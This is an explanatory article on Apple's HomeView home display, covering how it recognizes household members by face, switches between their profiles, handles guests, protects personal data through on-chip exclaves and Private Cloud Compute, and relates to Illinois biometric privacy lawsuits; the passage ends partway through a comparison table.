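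The effect of this condition therefore depends on what "recently" means, and Miller's account doesn't give a time limit. If the limit were five minutes, a phone left on a bedside table would soon stop meeting the condition, but its owner would have to keep picking it up to use HomeView. A limit of several hours would hardly matter for anyone who is at home and awake.

MacTechNews also doubted that "second factor" was the right description, because HomeView, like the HomePod, needs the phone nearby to fetch messages, regardless of security. On this view, the deliberate security measure appears to be the requirement that the owner unlocked the phone recently.

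The presumption that the home is safe is harder to accept than the phone rule. Apple recognizes faces to keep household members' information separate from one another, but the presumption treats those same people as safe. A teenager's messages to a friend, or a woman's messages to a lawyer about leaving her husband, need protection mainly from people who live in the house. The presumption is reasonable for strangers, since most of them never get near the kitchen counter.

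In Apple's defense, MacTechNews noted that many other manufacturers let an ordinary camera unlock an entire phone, which contains far more than HomeView shows. Olma thought Face ID would sometimes be overkill at home. That is probably right for most families, but someone with a serious reason to hide messages from another person in the house would be safer leaving personal content off.

### Which phones count

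Accounts differ on whether an older iPhone is enough. According to the stricter account, HomeView recognizes a person only if their device supports Apple Intelligence. Miller's summary of Gruber includes this condition, and Blake (2026), in *Apple’s New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer*, explains that HomeView would therefore treat the owner of a regular iPhone 15 as a stranger, and that an Apple Watch isn't enough either. The two articles aren't independent confirmations, because both rely on Gruber's one exchange with Apple's representatives, though Blake also cites Apple's fine print.

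Apple's October release suggests otherwise. It says that HomeView recognizes users by their faces and lets them reach their content in Messages, FaceTime, Calendar, Reminders and Find My. A separate sentence says that with an Apple Intelligence-enabled device, Siri AI can "also" draw on personal context. According to the November release, which MacDailyNews reproduced, personal content requires a paired iPhone or iPad that is present and recently unlocked. Blake's own November article also repeats the rule about Wi-Fi and unlocking without mentioning Apple Intelligence.

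It is therefore more likely that HomeView recognizes people with older paired devices and shows them their content, and that only Siri's personal answers need Apple Intelligence. Apple's written releases are better evidence on this than a conversation at a launch event, where "recognized" could easily have meant the full experience with Siri. But the releases don't explicitly say that recognition works with an older phone, so anyone buying HomeView for a household with older iPhones may want to test this while they can still return it.

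### Suspected fakes and lockouts

Apple relies only partly on the home being safe. According to pdfu, whose findings Blake reported on November 4, HomeView calculates a "face-liveliness score", an estimate of whether a live person is in front of the camera. After three suspected spoofing attempts against one profile, that person has to authenticate on their iPhone before HomeView shows their personal data again. The protection was active in HomeView software 27.2, the version that brought Siri AI to the device.

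This is stronger than the ordinary phone check because the owner has to respond to this particular problem. A phone upstairs that they unlocked ten minutes ago is no longer enough. Chawake thought the likely snoopers were siblings, who would be home at the same time as the phone, so the Wi-Fi rule wouldn't stop them.

A liveness score also has a threshold, so the check can make the same two kinds of error. It can accept a fake, or mistake a real person in poor light for one. A real user has three attempts before a lockout, and after that only needs to glance at a phone once.

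The same researcher found a second measure that Apple was still developing, modeled on the waiting times an iPhone imposes after repeated wrong passcodes. The owner could clear the first lockout immediately. The second would bring a wait of 1 hour, the third 4 hours, and each later one 8 hours. The lockout count would fall by one for every eight hours without a new lockout. If Ben's profile locked for a second time at noon and did not lock again before 8 p.m., the next lockout would again count as his second and bring a 1-hour wait. Unlike an iPhone, HomeView would never lock permanently and force a reset.

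Until Apple turns the waits on, the owner can clear every lockout at once from the phone. There is good reason to be cautious with the waits, because a sibling's prank could leave the person whose profile was attacked without their calendar for eight hours. That person may have done nothing, while the sibling loses nothing. Apple hadn't publicly documented either measure when Blake wrote.

### Google and Amazon

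Apple's rivals introduced household face recognition years earlier. Google launched Face Match in 2019 on the Nest Hub Max, a 10-inch smart display, and Amazon launched Visual ID in 2021 on the Echo Show 15. Both features were optional. Face Match users enrolled by scanning their faces with a phone, and the display did the matching, although Google said it would also occasionally process face data on its servers to improve quality. Amazon said Visual ID stored and processed face data on the device. This is how the features worked at launch, and both companies have since overhauled their assistants and hardware.

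HomeView's storage of face data is less unusual than Apple's talk of a new security architecture might suggest, since its rivals also promised to match faces on the device. The bigger difference is in how the displays get access to personal information. Google and Amazon keep much of the information their assistants use in an online account, so their displays could bring up a person's calendar after recognizing their face, even if their phone was out of the house. HomeView does this only when the phone is there. That protects people who are out, but someone whose phone battery has died also loses their personal screen, which was less of a problem with Google's and Amazon's older design.

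Both companies also sell security cameras that recognize faces, but the rules differ from those for their displays. Google's Nest cameras save snapshots of each recognized face in a library that every home member in the app can open, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. The cameras also use clues such as body size and clothing color when a face isn't visible. Amazon's Ring cameras take a photo when they detect a face and add it to a library. Only the account's owner can set up and manage that library.

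These cameras collect pictures of people who never enrolled, such as a neighbor or a courier, so that the owner can name them later. HomeView only names people who have enrolled, and Apple says it throws away the images, so a dinner guest doesn't end up in an album that the hosts can browse. It still has to analyze a visitor's face for a moment to find out that it matches nobody, which matters for biometric privacy law.

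## How HomeView switches between people

After HomeView matches a face to a household member, it has to display that person's content, get answers from their phone, and hide it all when someone else takes over. Apple showed one such handover in the second demonstration of October 13.

### The flight and the coffee maker

After the recipe scene, a different member of the household took over. According to the Reuters report on KSL, Siri AI used this second person's text messages to tell them when a friend's early-morning flight would land and how long the friend would take to arrive. It also set a coffee maker to run a few minutes ahead of time, presumably so the coffee would be ready when the friend walked in.

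HomeView recognized the resident, not the visiting friend. Reuters doesn't describe it identifying an arriving guest by face, though a short description of the scene can give that impression. The friend appeared in the demonstration only as the subject of a text message, and didn't need to be enrolled or to own an Apple device.

Reuters confirms that Siri used private messages and a connected appliance. It doesn't confirm that Siri used live information about flights or traffic.

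The messages show the switch most clearly. Finding them takes the same kind of search of the user's iPhone index as finding the recipe, but HomeView now had to search a different person's phone. The scene is reasonable evidence that switching works at least once, between two people, when one steps in after the other.

The source of the travel time is less clear. According to Reuters, information about both the landing and the time the friend would need to arrive came from text messages. Read literally, this means the friend had supplied both, perhaps by writing "landing at 6:10, should be at yours by 7:15", and Siri only had to find and interpret the message. Siri could also have taken the landing time from the message and estimated the drive from a map, or looked up the flight's current status and the traffic. An iPhone can already show a flight's status when its owner taps the flight number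 in a message, so a live lookup is plausible, but Reuters doesn't mention one.

The difference matters when a flight is late. Suppose the friend is due to land at 6:10, needs 25 minutes to get out of the airport and then drives for 40. They would arrive at 7:15, so the coffee maker should start at about 7:10. If the plane lands 50 minutes late and Siri has relied on the message, the coffee maker still starts at 7:10, and the coffee has been standing for most of an hour when the friend arrives at 8:05. Looking up the flight once might not help either, because if the resident made the request the evening before, the flight was probably still on schedule. Siri would have to keep checking overnight and move the start time, which is a different ability from answering a question. Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that Apple showed this ability.

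Reuters wrote that Siri was "teeing up" the coffee maker, which sounds more like scheduling it than brewing coffee in front of the audience. The report doesn't name the machine or explain how HomeView controlled it. HomeView most likely used Apple's Home app, with either a connected coffee maker or an ordinary one on a smart plug. A smart plug can only turn the power on and off, so it works with a machine that starts brewing as soon as it has power, but many newer ones need a button press. With either setup, someone has to add the water and coffee the night before.

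### What changes along with the person

Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, described HomeView in Apple's October release as shifting "from a household screen to your own experience". Everybody sees the household screen, which can show one of several designs that Apple calls "faces", as on the Apple Watch. One face displays photos from a shared album that relatives elsewhere can add to. Each recognized person also has a Home Screen with their own apps and widgets.

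When HomeView switches to a new person, it has to change more than the Home Screen. It also has to show that person's messages and calendar and consult their iPhone instead of the last person's. The reviewer Jason Snell, quoted in *Jason Snell’s HomeView Review* (Gruber, 2026), found that HomeView uses CarPlay, Apple's system for cars, to display apps running on a person's iPhone. So when Ben takes over from Ana, the apps from Ana's phone should probably disappear.

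Apple says HomeView also adopts a person's settings for how expressive Siri's voice is and how fast it talks, which people can adjust on a compatible personal device.

HomeView also links each conversation to a person, who can pick it up on another device. This is convenient when HomeView identifies the person correctly. If it mistakes Ben for Ana, Ben's question could presumably end up in Ana's history on her phone, laptop and watch. A wrong Home Screen disappears when somebody notices it, but Ana may still find Ben's conversation in her history a week later.

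HomeView also adjusts the display for distance, showing simpler information that people can read from across the room and adding detail as someone comes closer. Apple presents this as a legibility feature, but it could also help with privacy if personal details appeared only at close range. Apple hasn't specified how close a person must be before their own Home Screen replaces the household one.

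If HomeView switched as soon as it saw a new face, the screen would keep changing as people crossed the kitchen, and Ana might lose a recipe halfway through because Ben had come in for a glass of water. If it waited longer, Ana's messages could stay on the screen after she had left the room. The second problem is worse for privacy, and it can occur even when face recognition makes no mistakes. A sensible design would switch slowly while the current person is still there and clear the screen quickly once they leave. Apple hasn't published how long HomeView waits in either case.

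Switching is also one of the better answers to a doubt the software developer Michael Tsai raised on the day of the announcement. In *HomeView*, Tsai (2026) wrote that he couldn't imagine what he would use the device for and asked why he wouldn't just use an old iPad or iPhone, which is wireless and supports more apps. An old iPad on the kitchen counter normally stays signed in to one person's account, so it shows that person's messages to everyone, or to nobody if they turn messages off. One MacRumors reader complained in August that iPads are shared devices in practice and ought to have user profiles like a Mac. HomeView has profiles, which could matter more than the missing apps to a family that wants a shared calendar screen, though they don't help someone who lives alone.

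### What guests can use

Apple told Reuters that some features, such as weather and thermostat controls, are available to any user, so visitors should not have to enroll to turn up the heating. Its release says that guests can also enjoy shared photo albums and music, and that anyone in the home can ask Siri about virtually any topic.

| Feature | Guest or unrecognized person | Recognized household member |
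|---|---|---|
| Weather and thermostat | Yes | Yes |
| Shared photo albums and music | Yes | Yes |
| General questions to Siri | Yes | Yes |
| Messages, Calendar, Reminders and other personal content | No | Their own, if their phone or tablet meets the conditions |
| Siri answers from personal context | No | Their own, with an Apple Intelligence device |
| Door locks and camera feeds | Not specified | Not specified for each person |

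The last row deserves more attention than Apple has given it. Apple's product page shows a smart-home screen with a thermostat set to 68 degrees, lights, a door lock, a "Morning Routine" and the picture from a front-door camera. If guests can use the thermostat on that screen, readers may wonder whether they can also use the lock. A babysitter may need to lock the door at night, but a plumber has no reason to watch the front-door camera.

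The lock is probably less of a risk than it seems, since someone in the kitchen can usually open the front door by hand. Voice is the exception, because HomeView's microphones can pick up a person speaking loudly outside an open window. A household with a connected lock should find out whether Siri will open it for an unfamiliar voice before putting HomeView near a window.

HomeView would presumably also treat some family members as guests. Miller reported that recognition depends on having a registered personal device, so a six-year-old with no iPhone or iPad would presumably get the same screen as a dinner guest. So would Ana when her phone is out of the house, and the seventh member of a family of seven, because HomeView recognizes only six people. One family member also can't sign up all the others. Gruber's wife and son had to complete their part of the setup before HomeView would recognize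 them.

For many families, what guests can do may matter more than the personal features. In August, another MacRumors reader wrote that much of the appeal of such a device would be that guests and children could control lights without an iPhone or registered biometrics. He was happy for calendars and reminders to be personal, and Apple has divided the features roughly this way.

### Several people at once

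The second demonstration was easy in one respect, because one person took over from another. Kitchens are busier than that, which Apple acknowledged by also showing HomeView "juggling" a family's requests in the morning rush. Reuters doesn't report how many people took part, whether they talked over one another or whether the screen changed with each request. The scene therefore shows that HomeView can handle a series of requests from different people in a script Apple had prepared, but it gives little indication of how well HomeView would work with people talking at once in a noisy kitchen.

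Apple told Reuters that HomeView chooses whom to prioritize based on who last touched it "and other factors". Apple's Kaiann Drance said, "There is a logic built in to kind of manage that experience," but Apple hasn't published that logic.

Touch is a sensible place to start because people often walk past a screen or glance at it without wanting anything, but they rarely touch it by accident. HomeView has no fingerprint reader, so it can't tell from a tap alone who touched the screen. It presumably uses the camera to attribute the tap to the recognized person who is closest or best placed to have made it. That should work when one person is at the counter, but it could go wrong when Ben reaches past Ana to turn down the music.

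Touch is even less useful for identifying who made a spoken request, and spoken requests are the main reason to have an assistant in a kitchen. If Ana tapped the screen a minute ago and Ben now speaks from the stove, HomeView should answer Ben, even though Ana touched it last. The "other factors" therefore almost certainly include the speaker's voice. They may also include who is nearest, who is facing the screen and how long ago the last tap was, but these are guesses.

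HomeView may need to determine separately whose Home Screen to show and whose data to use for a spoken question. It could leave Ana's calendar on the screen while Siri tells Ben about his appointment. Or it could switch everything to Ben, which is simpler but would replace Ana's calendar while she is reading it.

Follow-up questions make this even harder, because Siri AI retains what people have just said. Suppose Ana asks when her friend's flight lands, and Ben, standing next to her, says, "And what about tomorrow?" He might mean flights, the weather or his own calendar. Siri has to determine whether he is continuing Ana's conversation and, if so, whether it should use her messages to answer him. This problem seldom arose with the old Siri, which handled follow-up questions poorly.

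Lilian Rincon, who runs product marketing for AI at Apple, told Reuters that Siri AI deliberately doesn't end each interaction with a question meant to draw out more conversation. She said Apple didn't want to chase engagement. On a shared device, leaving out the question may also make it a little clearer when one person has finished and the next can start.

### Two residents and a guest

One example shows most of these gaps. Ana and Ben have both enrolled, and their phones meet HomeView's conditions. Their friend Carla, who is staying for the weekend, hasn't enrolled. All three are in the kitchen at 7:30 in the morning.

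Ana taps the screen to check her calendar. Her Home Screen should appear because HomeView recognizes her, she was the last person to touch it, and nobody else is asking for anything. Apple's description covers this step.

Ben, who is making toast, then asks, "What time is my appointment?" If HomeView followed the last touch alone, Siri would read out Ana's appointment, giving Ben the wrong answer and breaching Ana's privacy. If HomeView recognizes Ben's voice, Siri can answer from his phone. HomeView would probably do this, but Apple hasn't specified which signal takes priority when touch and voice point to different people.

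Suppose Siri correctly recognizes Ben when he asks a question, gets the answer from his phone, and announces that he is due at a fertility clinic at nine. Ana and Carla both hear it. Ben's private information has then reached someone he may not have wanted to tell, even though face and voice recognition worked perfectly.

Apple's promise that personal content "stays private from others" can mean that Carla can't open Ben's calendar, which software can enforce. It can also mean that Carla won't learn what is in the calendar, which is much harder to guarantee on a device with a loudspeaker and a screen that people can see from the table. Apple presumes that the home is a safe space, which suggests that it meant the first.

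When HomeView's camera sees somebody it doesn't recognize, Siri could give only the time of the appointment, show the answer without speaking it or send it to Ben's phone. Each option would make HomeView slower or less useful on the many mornings when nobody minds sharing the answer, and the camera can't see a person listening from the hallway. Apple hasn't said whether HomeView takes any of these precautions. Until Apple does, people in shared homes should probably assume that anyone in the room can see or hear the answer.

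Carla then taps the screen to skip a song while Ana's calendar is still showing, making Carla the last person to have touched HomeView. The cautious response would be to skip the song and return to the household screen, but Ana is standing right behind her. If HomeView attributes the tap to Ana, or keeps Ana's Home Screen open because it can still see her, Carla could scroll through Ana's appointments or open her messages. Ana would be there to object, but the situation is more worrying if she has just turned away to find her keys.

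### When HomeView isn't sure

Apple planned for at least some of this uncertainty. MacRumors' *Home Hub Code Hints at Face-Based Profile Switching* describes prompts from August, found in an update to Apple's Mac software. One asks people to repeat a request in front of the camera. Another tells people to select themselves in Control Center, the panel for quick settings, if HomeView can't identify them.

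In each case HomeView withholds the private information and prompts the person to act, rather than guessing who they are. This is the right choice for a shared device, because a needless prompt takes only a few seconds, while a wrong guess can show Ana's messages to Ben. But those seconds add up, and someone cooking with dough on their hands will not enjoy walking to the counter to ask again, or opening Control Center to find their own name.

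In the kitchen with Ana, Ben and Carla, the request to come closer and ask again would help if the toaster's noise kept HomeView from identifying Ben's voice. It wouldn't stop Carla from hearing the answer when HomeView had already identified Ben with high confidence. The messages appear only when HomeView detects uncertainty, so none would appear if it mistook one person for another with high confidence.

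Apple may have changed these rules before the product went on sale. Of the prompts, only the request to step in front of the device has been confirmed since August. Owners can check most of the prompts in a few minutes by asking for their next appointment from behind the screen, then again with ambient sensing turned off.

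## What Apple promised about privacy

Apple designed HomeView's switching rules to keep Ana's messages from Ben. The company's privacy promises also cover access by burglars, hackers, advertisers and Apple itself. At the October event, it promised safeguards that would prevent Apple from obtaining people's information, according to the Reuters report on KSL.

Some of these promises rest on design, where Apple built the system so that it can't do something, and others rest on policy, where Apple could do it but says it won't. A promise based on design is usually stronger, because a company can change a policy quickly, while changing the design takes engineering work and may leave traces that outsiders can find. But this is a difference of degree, because Apple can alter much of HomeView's design with a software update.

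### No private data on HomeView

Apple promised that HomeView itself stores no private data, which mainly protects against someone who gets hold of the device. Messages and calendar entries stay on each person's iPhone, so someone who steals HomeView, or buys it second-hand from an owner who forgot to erase it, doesn't get the family's messages.

Apple's promise about HomeView's design is narrower than it sounds. HomeView has to hold a message in memory for at least as long as the message is on the screen, so Apple can only mean that HomeView doesn't keep it afterwards. A burglar who stole the device would still have the household's face and voice templates and presumably its Wi-Fi password, though the templates are in protected storage and would be hard to extract.

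Switching off a phone's Wi-Fi shows whether its owner's messages disappear from the screen, but not whether a copy remains in HomeView's storage. To check for a copy, a researcher would have to get past the encryption or study the software that writes to the storage. Security researchers do this kind of work on iPhones, but it takes time, and by early December HomeView had been on sale for only three weeks.

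### The walled-off part of the chip

Reuters also reported that Apple designed HomeView's A18 chip to process encrypted user data in a walled-off part. The report doesn't name that part, and Apple's chips have more than one. Apple probably meant the Secure Exclaves, since HomeView's person recognition runs in them. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a different, similarly named subsystem, separate from the main processor, that is meant to keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker takes over the core of the operating system.

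The threat in both cases is an attacker who controls the main operating system. On many computers, such an attacker can also turn on the camera. Pogorelec explains that Apple tries to prevent this by running the exclaves on their own small operating system. A monitor with more authority than the main system's core keeps the main system out of the exclaves' memory. Apple checks every connection between the two sides so that only a short, defined list of facts can get out.

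The exclaves have two modes. In ambient mode, HomeView monitors video and sound for particular triggers, and the main system receives only facts such as "an enrolled person is here". In active mode, the main system receives the full video and sound. A component called the Exclave Indicator Controller, which directly controls HomeView's indicator light, allows this only after confirming that the light is bright enough to see and has been on for long enough. If this works as Apple describes, an attacker who had taken over the main system still couldn't film the kitchen with the light off.

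This is the most carefully engineered of Apple's promises, but it covers less than a reader of the Reuters report might assume. According to Qureshi, active mode includes video calls and direct conversations with Siri, so a spoken request has to leave the exclaves for Siri to answer it. A message on the screen probably has to pass through the main operating system too, because Apple hasn't described any exclave that displays Messages. The exclaves therefore protect what happens in the room better than they protect the private information that HomeView shows.

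A chip normally has to decrypt encrypted data before processing it, so a flaw inside an exclave could still expose the data it was processing. Apple has published enough about the architecture for specialists to look for such flaws, and they can also reverse-engineer the software, but most owners can only check that the light comes on during a FaceTime call.

### No use for marketing

According to Reuters, Apple said it uses none of the data for marketing, including its own advertising. The promise about its own advertising matters because Apple sells ads, including places in App Store search results. A company that learned from someone's messages that they were expecting a baby could make money from knowing that.

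Apple's Kaiann Drance told Reuters that the company had talked about "not building a marketing profile". This is mostly a matter of policy. Outsiders can't inspect Apple's advertising systems, but regulators and courts can demand documents, and Apple could face a case for deceiving its customers if it broke this public promise. Apple's policies on Siri have let users down before. In 2019 the company apologized after news reports revealed that contractors had been listening to some Siri recordings, and it then made such reviews optional.

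The design also helps, because Apple can't choose advertisements based on messages it can't read. The policy matters most for information Apple can read, which probably includes the songs someone plays on Apple Music. Reuters doesn't make clear whether the promise covers songs played on HomeView or only private data from the phone.

### Private from the rest of the household

In its October release, Apple promised that personal content "stays private from others". This promise is about people who share a kitchen, and it depends on HomeView matching the right face and on the owner's phone meeting Apple's conditions. The design can therefore fail by accident, without anybody breaking in.

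It's also the promise that owners can test best. Two people could spend an evening trying to open each other's calendars, in good light and bad. If they try 50 times and never succeed, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 6%, by a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tries). But a rate of 5% would still let a snooper in about once every 20 tries. Getting the figure down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without either of them getting in, which is too many for a family to do.

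On its product page, Apple sums up the device as "Private for all". No test of the calendar could confirm a claim that broad, because anyone in the room can still overhear Siri's answer.

### When a request leaves the house

Data that stays at home is easy to keep from Apple, but some Siri AI requests go to Apple's servers, and Apple hasn't published a list of which ones. "Turn off the lights" could easily be processed at home, while a request that involves finding a recipe, searching for a market and changing a list is more likely to need a server.

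Whether a question is processed at home may also depend on the phone. According to Apple's June announcement, its most powerful on-device model runs on the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro, among other devices, but not on the iPhone 15 Pro, which still qualifies for Siri AI. It is unclear whether HomeView relies on the phone's model for personal questions. If it does, the same question might be processed at home for Ana but on a server for Ben.

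#### Private Cloud Compute

A server has to read a request to answer it. With an ordinary cloud service, the company can usually read it too, and customers have to trust it not to look. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that Apple itself could not read requests. Before a device sends anything, it checks that the server is running software that Apple has listed in a public log, and it encrypts the request so that only such servers can open it. The server deletes the request after answering, and Apple's engineers cannot log in to look at one in progress.

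The design also aims to stop anyone from targeting a particular person. If a spy could steer a politician's requests to one tampered server, securing the other servers wouldn't protect the politician. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, an AI-written summary of Apple's documentation, reports that neither outside attackers nor Apple's staff have a technical way to single out someone's data. An attacker would have to break into the system as a whole, which is harder to do and easier to notice.

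Apple says that independent experts can inspect the software that runs on these servers. This reduces how much customers have to trust Apple, but doesn't remove the need for trust. The device relies on a chip in the server to correctly identify the software that is running, and Apple designs that chip. Experts who study the software also can't enter the data center to check whether anyone has tampered with the machines.

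Personal data reaches Apple's servers, but Apple promises that nobody can keep it there or read it for any purpose other than the one it was sent for. "Out of Apple's hands" is a fair description if the design works, but it does not mean that the data never leaves home.

#### Google's models

SiliconANGLE's *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini* (2026) and Herrera both report that Siri AI is built on Google's Gemini models. Many people will find this alarming because Google earns most of its money from advertising, but whether they should be alarmed depends on where the model runs.

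An AI model is a large file of numbers, so if Apple runs a model based on Gemini on its own servers, Google learns nothing from the requests. Apple could also rent machines from Google and run Private Cloud Compute on them. Google would then have physical access to the hardware but, if the design worked as intended, still couldn't read the requests. The worst arrangement for privacy would be for Apple to send requests to Google's own AI service, because privacy would then depend on Google's promises as well as Apple's.

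Apple says that its models run on devices and on Private Cloud Compute, and that personal data there is not accessible "to Apple or anyone else". That rules out the last arrangement for requests that Private Cloud Compute handles, but Apple doesn't say there whose buildings the servers are in. On the available evidence, it's reasonable to believe that Google helped make the model and doesn't see what people ask it, though the claim that Google doesn't see requests rests on Apple's word and whatever outside experts have been able to verify.

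#### Web searches

Siri AI gets up-to-date information from the web, so it has to send part of some requests beyond Apple's servers. The search for a farmers' market requires a rough location, and a question about a friend's flight may require the flight number.

These fragments are usually harmless, but they can come from private messages. Suppose Ben's doctor texts him the name of a new medicine, and he asks Siri whether he can drink wine with it. Siri may look up the medicine on the web. The search provider then receives the medicine's name, even if Private Cloud Compute has deleted everything. Apple could reduce the risk by sending the search from its own servers without Ben's name or internet address. Apple didn't explain in its June announcement whether it does this or which search provider it uses.

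#### Conversation history

The Siri app saves conversations and syncs them to the person's other devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple's statement that Private Cloud Compute doesn't store personal data does not apply to this saved copy. The history contains the person's questions and Siri's answers, which may quote messages and emails, so it could collect private information from across the phone in one place.

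Apple says the history syncs "privately", but it didn't specify in the June announcement or the October release which of two kinds of iCloud protection Siri conversations have. Some iCloud data is end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the user's own devices have the keys and Apple can't read what it stores. For other data, Apple also has keys unless the user turns on an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection. Apple says it doesn't use this data for advertising, but it could read it if a court ordered it to hand the data over.

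The flight example from the October demonstration shows how well Apple's privacy promise holds at each step. The friend's text message stays on the resident's iPhone until the search finds it. Its contents may then go to Private Cloud Compute, where Apple has a strong case that it can't read them. If Siri checks the flight online, the flight number goes to an outside service, probably without the friend's name. Siri's answer, including the friend's arrival time, then goes into the resident's history, which Apple stores. Whether Apple can read that history is the least clear part. People who worry about this can turn on Advanced Data Protection and delete sensitive conversations.

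### Follow-up questions

Apple's Lilian Rincon said Siri AI deliberately doesn't end every answer with another question, such as whether the user would like a meal plan to go with a recipe. Reuters said such questions are designed to get more information from users.

The more questions people answer, the more they reveal about themselves, and on a shared device they answer out loud. If Siri told Ben about his clinic appointment and then asked how he was feeling about it, he might say something in front of Carla that he would rather have kept private.

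But the choice is mainly about attention. A company that sells advertising or wants to boast about usage figures benefits from long conversations, while Apple earns most of its money from devices and services and doesn't need them. Siri AI also needs to ask less because it can look in the user's messages. An assistant that reads everything without asking questions may have far more information about a person than one that ends every answer with a question. Siri still has to ask some questions, such as which of two Annas the user wants to text.

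Owners can check this claim by using Siri for a day, but Apple could change Siri's behavior in the next update.

### A camera in a shared room

The simplest objection to HomeView is that people don't want a camera pointed at them in the kitchen. Its camera and microphones have to stay on for the device to recognize anyone. If a household puts HomeView in the hallway, everyone who comes in will walk past it.

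Apple responds to privacy concerns with the exclave design. In the November post that Tsai quotes, the company wrote that ambient sensing "must never record audio or video" or expose it to the rest of the operating system. With this design, Apple addresses fears about hackers and about Apple itself better than most smart-home companies do.

The light is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the camera is looking, because it stays off during ambient sensing. Qureshi explains that if it were on all the time, people couldn't tell background sensing from recording. That's a good reason not to use the same light for both, but Apple could have added a second, dimmer one in another color. Without one, a guest can't tell from the light whether HomeView is searching the room for faces or its owner has turned ambient sensing off.

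Apple may be planning to use the camera for more than calls and recognition. On November 1, Mangalam (2026), in *Apple might be turning its HomeView into a security camera*, reported that someone had found signs in the software of a security camera feature that could detect motion, stream live video and record through HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's system for home security footage. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView security camera mode spotted in Apple’s software*, traced the code to HomeView Software 27.2 and noted that Apple hadn't announced the feature. A week later, Morgan (2026), in *Your Apple HomeView could be used as a security camera*, still called it a potential update. Companies often leave code for unfinished features in their software, and some are never released.

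A security-camera mode wouldn't necessarily break Apple's promise about ambient sensing, because recording would presumably count as active mode and turn on the light. But it would change what people agree to when they accept HomeView in a room. A babysitter might accept a display that discards every image but object to one that films the living room while the parents are out. If Apple releases the feature, a household that already has HomeView could turn it on without buying or installing anything, and visitors would have little reason to notice.

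### Guests, children and friends

HomeView briefly analyzes guests' faces without their consent. Apple responds that it discards the images and that the exclaves release only a few facts. These protections greatly limit the harm, but the guests still haven't agreed. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) asks whether consent for video doorbells must come from the person who bought the camera or the person it learns to recognize. With HomeView, the buyer consents on behalf of guests.

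This seems a minor wrong if the analysis lasts a fraction of a second and no data is kept. A host could correct it by telling guests about the device or turning off ambient sensing, though few will think to do either.

Children are a harder case because a ten-year-old can't really judge what it means to have a template of their face on a device in the kitchen. A parent decides for them, as parents often do, and the decision is easy to undo if deleting the child's profile also deletes the template. HomeView recognizes only people with a registered phone or tablet, so most very young children won't be enrolled. Teenagers are more likely to have a registered device, but they are also more likely to object. If a parent insists that a fifteen-year-old enroll, the teenager gets their own screen, but the camera can also identify them when they come into the kitchen at two in the morning. Apple doesn't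 claim, in its October release or elsewhere, to offer parents a log of this.

The friend with the early flight sent a text to one person, who then had an AI system find it, interpret it and speak the answer aloud in a kitchen. If both of them use iPhones, the message was probably end-to-end encrypted in transit, and the friend may have chosen Messages for that reason. After it arrives, the recipient's software can send the message's contents to a server, and the friend has no setting to prevent this.

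Apple's promises treat the message as the recipient's data. They protect it from Apple, advertisers and the recipient's family, which also protects the friend who sent it, but they give the friend no say. In Apple's defense, people have always been able to show a letter to someone else or read it aloud, and software has searched old emails for decades. The friend's lack of say matters little when the message gives a flight time. It matters more when the message is about an illness or an affair, which the recipient might never repeat but Siri could bring up in answer to an innocent question such as "What's new with Carla?"

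### What Illinois law requires

The best-known American law on face data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers scans of face geometry, fingerprints and voiceprints, and it worries companies because ordinary people can sue under it. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

Before a company collects someone's biometric data, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* requires it to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, why, and for how long, and to get a written release. The person's legally authorized representative can receive the notice and sign instead, so a parent can presumably do this for a child, but a host can't do it for a dinner guest. The Act has accepted electronic signatures since August 2024, which makes it practical to ask for a release on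 a setup screen.

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15* also requires a company that possesses biometric data to publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

These duties apply to whoever collects or possesses the data. When Apple writes the software but the template is stored on a customer's own device, it isn't obvious that Apple does either. Two Illinois cases against Apple have depended on this question, with different results so far.

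#### Touch ID and Face ID

David Barnett, Ethel Burr and Michael Henderson sued Apple over the fingerprint and face data behind Touch ID and Face ID. A Cook County judge dismissed their complaint for good, and three justices of the Illinois Appellate Court upheld the dismissal in *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022). The court held that the users themselves possessed, captured and collected the data, as Maatman, Riley and Karasik explain in *Illinois Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Class Action Lawsuit*.

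Bloomberg Law's *Apple's Illinois Biometric Privacy Win Expands Compliance Tools* reports that three facts mattered to the court: customers chose to use an optional feature, their data stayed on their own devices, and Apple didn't collect or store it on separate servers. The law doesn't define "possession", and the National Law Review read the decision as supporting a narrow interpretation based on where the data is physically located. The court contrasted local storage with cloud storage, which takes the data out of the user's custody.

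#### The Photos app

The other case, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, began in 2020 and concerns the Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them, often those of people who don't own the phone. The plaintiffs say that users can't remove or disable the feature, according to Hunton's *BIPA Lawsuit Proceeds Against Apple in Federal Court*. In November 2020, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court in southern Illinois refused to dismiss the case, although she agreed with Apple that her court lacked jurisdiction over parts of it.

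In June 2021 she held that the law can apply to a company that doesn't have exclusive control of the data, so Apple might possess faceprints even though they are on users' own devices, as *Illinois Federal Court Rules Apple May Be in Possession of Biometric Data* (2021) reports. The plaintiffs argue that having the data on your phone doesn't mean you control it if Apple's software won't let you open, change or remove it.

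This ruling came 18 months before the appellate court decided *Barnett*, but *Barnett* didn't end the case. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, Rosenstengel allowed three groups of iPhone users to sue together. Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) puts their number at perhaps 6.5 million. At $1,000 each, that would be $6.5 billion, and Cities 92.9 also mentions a possible payout in the hundreds of millions or billions. The decision only settles who can sue together, and the court has not found that Apple broke the law.

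#### How this might apply to HomeView

These cases are a useful comparison because HomeView resembles each of the earlier features in some ways. Nothing in them makes HomeView unlawful, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

| | Touch ID and Face ID | Photos app | HomeView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | The person who sets up the feature | People who appear in the user's photos | People who enroll and, for a moment, others in view |
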